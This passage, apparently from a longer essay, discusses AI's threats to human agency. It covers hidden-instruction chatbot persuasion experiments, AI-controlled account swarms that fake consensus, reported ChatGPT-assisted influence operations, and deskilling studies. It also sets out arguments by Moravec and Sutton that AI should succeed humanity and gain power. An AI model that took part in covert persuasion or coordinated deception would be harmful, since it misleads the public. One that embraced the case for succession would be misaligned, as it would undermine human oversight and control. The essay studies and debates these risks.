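The subject seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen it because it touches on jobs and money. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered it. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the extra share of people who received the argument, which gives 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07. Rarity therefore explains only a factor of two. The remaining factor of five is probably due to how little the chatbot could say without being detected. It typically wrote 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

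Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. The experiment is good evidence that a company can't easily steer its users with a hidden change to a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains its model to persuade or chooses which sources the model relies on. The estimated effect of one percentage point could also decide a close election, though its margin of error includes zero.

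### Coordinated accounts

A campaign that can make an opinion look popular may not need to persuade anyone directly. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, coordinate with one another and adapt to people's responses. Thousands of these accounts could make it look as if rival parties agree on a fringe opinion. People are often influenced by what they think others believe, so some would adopt the opinion.

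Swarms could also damage a group's ability to get things right. The average of many people's estimates is often very accurate because their errors partly cancel out, but this works only if the errors are largely independent. If *n* people make equally large errors and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With no correlation, 1,000 people count as 1,000. If they have all read the same planted stories and the correlation rises to 0.1, they count as about ten. People would still cast every vote, but they would know far less between them.

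So far this is mostly a prediction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of swarms are emerging, but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that were much more conventional. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). They had more success when they invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen publications, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

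The Russian operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). AI produced only a minority of the Russian material. In both campaigns, the stories that spread furthest did so through editors and schools that people already trusted.

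OpenAI can report only on the campaigns it catches using its own models, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Likes also don't measure belief. Even so, the two campaigns fit the experimental evidence. AI is persuasive once it has someone's attention, but writing thousands of comments doesn't get that attention.

Comments that persuade nobody can still do harm if people conclude that most strangers online are fake. Schroeder and colleagues expect readers and ranking software to rely instead on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. Celebrities and large organisations would keep their audiences. An unknown person with a good argument would lose her audience, and she might struggle to prove she was human if anyone dismissed her as a bot. Readers might instead return to professional journalism, which would help as long as editors checked who their contributors were.

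### How a network corrects itself

Harari's concern about human agency centres on self-correcting mechanisms, which are ways to find and repair a network's errors from within. He told Gardels that a dictatorship sends all its information to one centre, while a democracy leaves most decisions to people and organisations elsewhere. Voters give a government power for a few years on condition that it gives the power back. Elections alone can't enforce that condition, because a ruler who controls the courts and the press can hold an election every four years and win 90% of the vote each time.

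A central AI could process far more information than Soviet planners could, but it would still make mistakes. Harari calls central control by AI without outside correction "a recipe for disaster".

Correcting a mistake usually requires somebody to notice the harm, trace it to a decision and find a better one. This is difficult when people can't follow how the decision came about, as happened in Britain with software much simpler than AI. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults made money appear to be missing from branches. Courts convicted more than 900 branch operators, many of them largely on Horizon's figures. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the defendants couldn't see the records that would have shown the faults. A High Court judge confirmed the faults in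 2019, and Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024.

The correction took two decades, but it happened because the accused knew they hadn't taken the money, and 555 of them sued together. Institutions now give AI many decisions where the people affected don't know whether the decision was wrong. A woman whose bank refuses her a loan, for example, doesn't know whether the bank misjudged the risk.

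Voters could still remove a government whose AI systems produced bad results, but the new government would inherit the same systems and might not know what to change. A judge could demand reasons for a decision, but a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it reached the decision. Independent AI auditors might help by examining far more decisions than any court could, as long as they didn't share the faults of the systems they audited. People would then need to understand only the cases where the auditors disagreed.

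### Influence, understanding and skill

People can lose influence over a decision, their understanding of it, or the skill to make it themselves, and these losses don't always happen together. Imagine a town that lets an AI system plan its bus routes. The council might be able to reject a timetable but have no idea why the system cut a route. A retired planner might understand why but get no reply to letters about it. After twenty years, the town may have no one left who can draw up a timetable. The council could still reject the system's timetable, but then it could only keep the old one or ask the system for another.

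The fear of gradual disempowerment is mainly about people losing influence, which is hard to measure. Skill is easier to measure, because researchers can take the AI away and see how people perform.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often doctors found growths in the bowel without AI before and after they began using it in some examinations. The AI, introduced at four Polish clinics, highlights growths during the examination. In examinations without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced specialists. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between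 the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of it.

Researchers have tested how AI affects learning by randomising who can use it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without one, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did not significantly harm exam results. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't.

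The pupils and programmers learned less, but they didn't lose skills they already had. This matters because somebody will have to check the work of AI systems after today's experts retire. None of this research shows a general decline in the ability to think. Irene Tracey feared such a decline when she told Harari at Davos that students were overusing ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch. The results for the version that gave hints suggest that the harm depends on how people use AI.

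Losing a skill may not matter if the machine is reliable and always available. Few people regret that they can't calculate square roots by hand. When failure would be dangerous, an institution can deliberately preserve the skill. The United States Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, many years after dropping it, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. Such training costs money every year and seems pointless until it is needed, so competing companies have little reason to pay for it.

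### Systems that nobody fully understands

People already depend on systems that no one understands as a whole, such as the market as Hayek described it and science as Polanyi described it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. If people can live well with these, they may also be able to live well with AI whose reasoning they can't follow.

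This is a good reply to the claim that people must understand every decision that affects them. It doesn't fully answer Harari, because somebody understands each part of a market or a science. A miner knows the mine, a chemist knows the reaction, and Polanyi's scientists can catch one another's mistakes because their specialities overlap. If AI systems made a discovery, checked it and applied it, people might not understand any part of the process well enough to correct it.

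Like the shoe shop's owner with the stock program, people could rely on aspirin because they could judge the results and stop using it. It also helped that patients could tell within an hour whether their headache had gone. People would probably notice the mistakes of an AI system that plans bus routes soon enough to correct them, but they might notice the mistakes of one that manages pensions too late, since these could take thirty years to appear.

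### A society with nobody there to benefit

So far, a network's value has depended on what it does for people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes a "Disneyland with no children", a society with no people or conscious machines, and so with nobody left to benefit.

Competition could produce such a society step by step. Bostrom starts with digital minds that do most of the work and are cheap to copy. Minds that spend time on music, jokes or friendship lose work to minds that don't. Companies may then stop needing whole minds. A human brain combines planning, language and calculation because it can't swap parts with other brains. Software can, so a company could rent the best planning module from one supplier and the best language module from another. The combination might do everything a mind does without being a person.

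Bostrom presents a society with no conscious members as an extreme case and doesn't predict it. Consciousness may be useful for intelligent work, or impossible to separate from it. If neither is true, such a society could go on proving theorems and building cities for millions of years without any of it mattering to anyone.

Some philosophers would still see value in a network without people. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody ever saw either. By the same reasoning, a network that discovered deep mathematics would have some value even if nobody appreciated it. But Moore also thought the value of unseen beauty was negligible compared with the value of someone enjoying it, so on his view the network's discoveries would not make up for losing the people who could have enjoyed them.

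### AI as humanity's successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people and did not regard this as a loss. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. People would benefit from the machines' work for a while and then fade away, as parents do. Moravec thought very little need be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about the people who made them. In his later book *Robot*, he wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

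The society Moravec imagined, unlike Bostrom's empty one, would have minds in it. He believed that a person consists of a pattern and the process that goes on in it, and that the material doesn't matter. A machine with the right pattern would therefore have a mind in the full sense, and people could join the machines by transferring their minds, piece by piece, into a computer.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the method by which AI systems learn from reward, made a similar case in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no government speaks for humanity or can impose one plan on it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AI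 or to AI-enhanced people.

Sutton sees this as a great event in the history of the universe. Life has so far come from replication, in which organisms copy themselves without understanding how they work. Intelligent machines would be designed, and could redesign themselves because they would understand how they were made. Sutton says people can choose whether to regard these machines as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He would try to give them good values, as parents do, but thinks parents who insist on controlling their children's whole lives go too far.

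Kulveit and colleagues start from similar premises about competition and weak coordination, but regard the outcome as a disaster. The two sides could therefore agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether to welcome it. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it good or give anyone a reason to speed it up.

### Whether AI members have lives that matter

The comparison with children assumes that AI members can benefit from what they inherit. Parents are glad to leave a house to a daughter because she will enjoy living in it. They would feel differently about leaving it to a machine that couldn't enjoy anything, however capable it was. Sutton argues mostly from intelligence and says little about experience, so his argument alone doesn't rule out Bostrom's empty society.

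An AI system would matter morally if it had experiences, such as pleasure or pain. Some philosophers think having interests would be enough, meaning that things could go well or badly for the system, perhaps because it had lasting goals of its own. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

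Asking AI systems whether they have feelings doesn't settle whether they do. As Harari said at Davos, a model that has read countless love poems can describe love better than any poet without feeling it. And if a model did have feelings, a company could train it to deny them.

Suppose AI members have experiences, and good ones. A town of 1,000 people could then be asked to make way for 10,000 happy AI residents. If the town can't support both groups, someone who judges outcomes only by total happiness may have to agree. If it can, even that person would prefer 11,000 residents to 10,000, and so would have a reason to add the AI residents but not to remove the people.

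Many philosophers reject the exchange even when there isn't room for everyone. The 1,000 people already have plans, friends and children, and would be worse off for losing them. The AI residents don't exist yet, so no one is worse off if the town never creates them. On this view, killing one person to create a happier one is wrong, and doing it to a whole population is wrong for the same reason.

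How much people would lose depends partly on how they disappear. In Moravec's scenario they grow old in comfort and leave only machines as successors, which harms them far less than violence or hunger would. It could still wrong them if they wanted human grandchildren, or a say in how their society is run, and the machines had taken both decisions from them. If every person freely chose to have no children or to become a machine, the objection would be much weaker. But by Sutton's own premise that nobody speaks for humanity, nobody could consent to this for the rest.

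Uncertainty about whether AIs have experiences is a reason to wait, because humans could still hand over to AI later, once they know more, but couldn't come back if they had disappeared and their successors turned out to feel nothing. Even people who care mainly about a vast future would lose little by waiting. Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, for someone who wants to maximise total well-being, lowering the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Sutton would probably answer that nobody could impose the delay.
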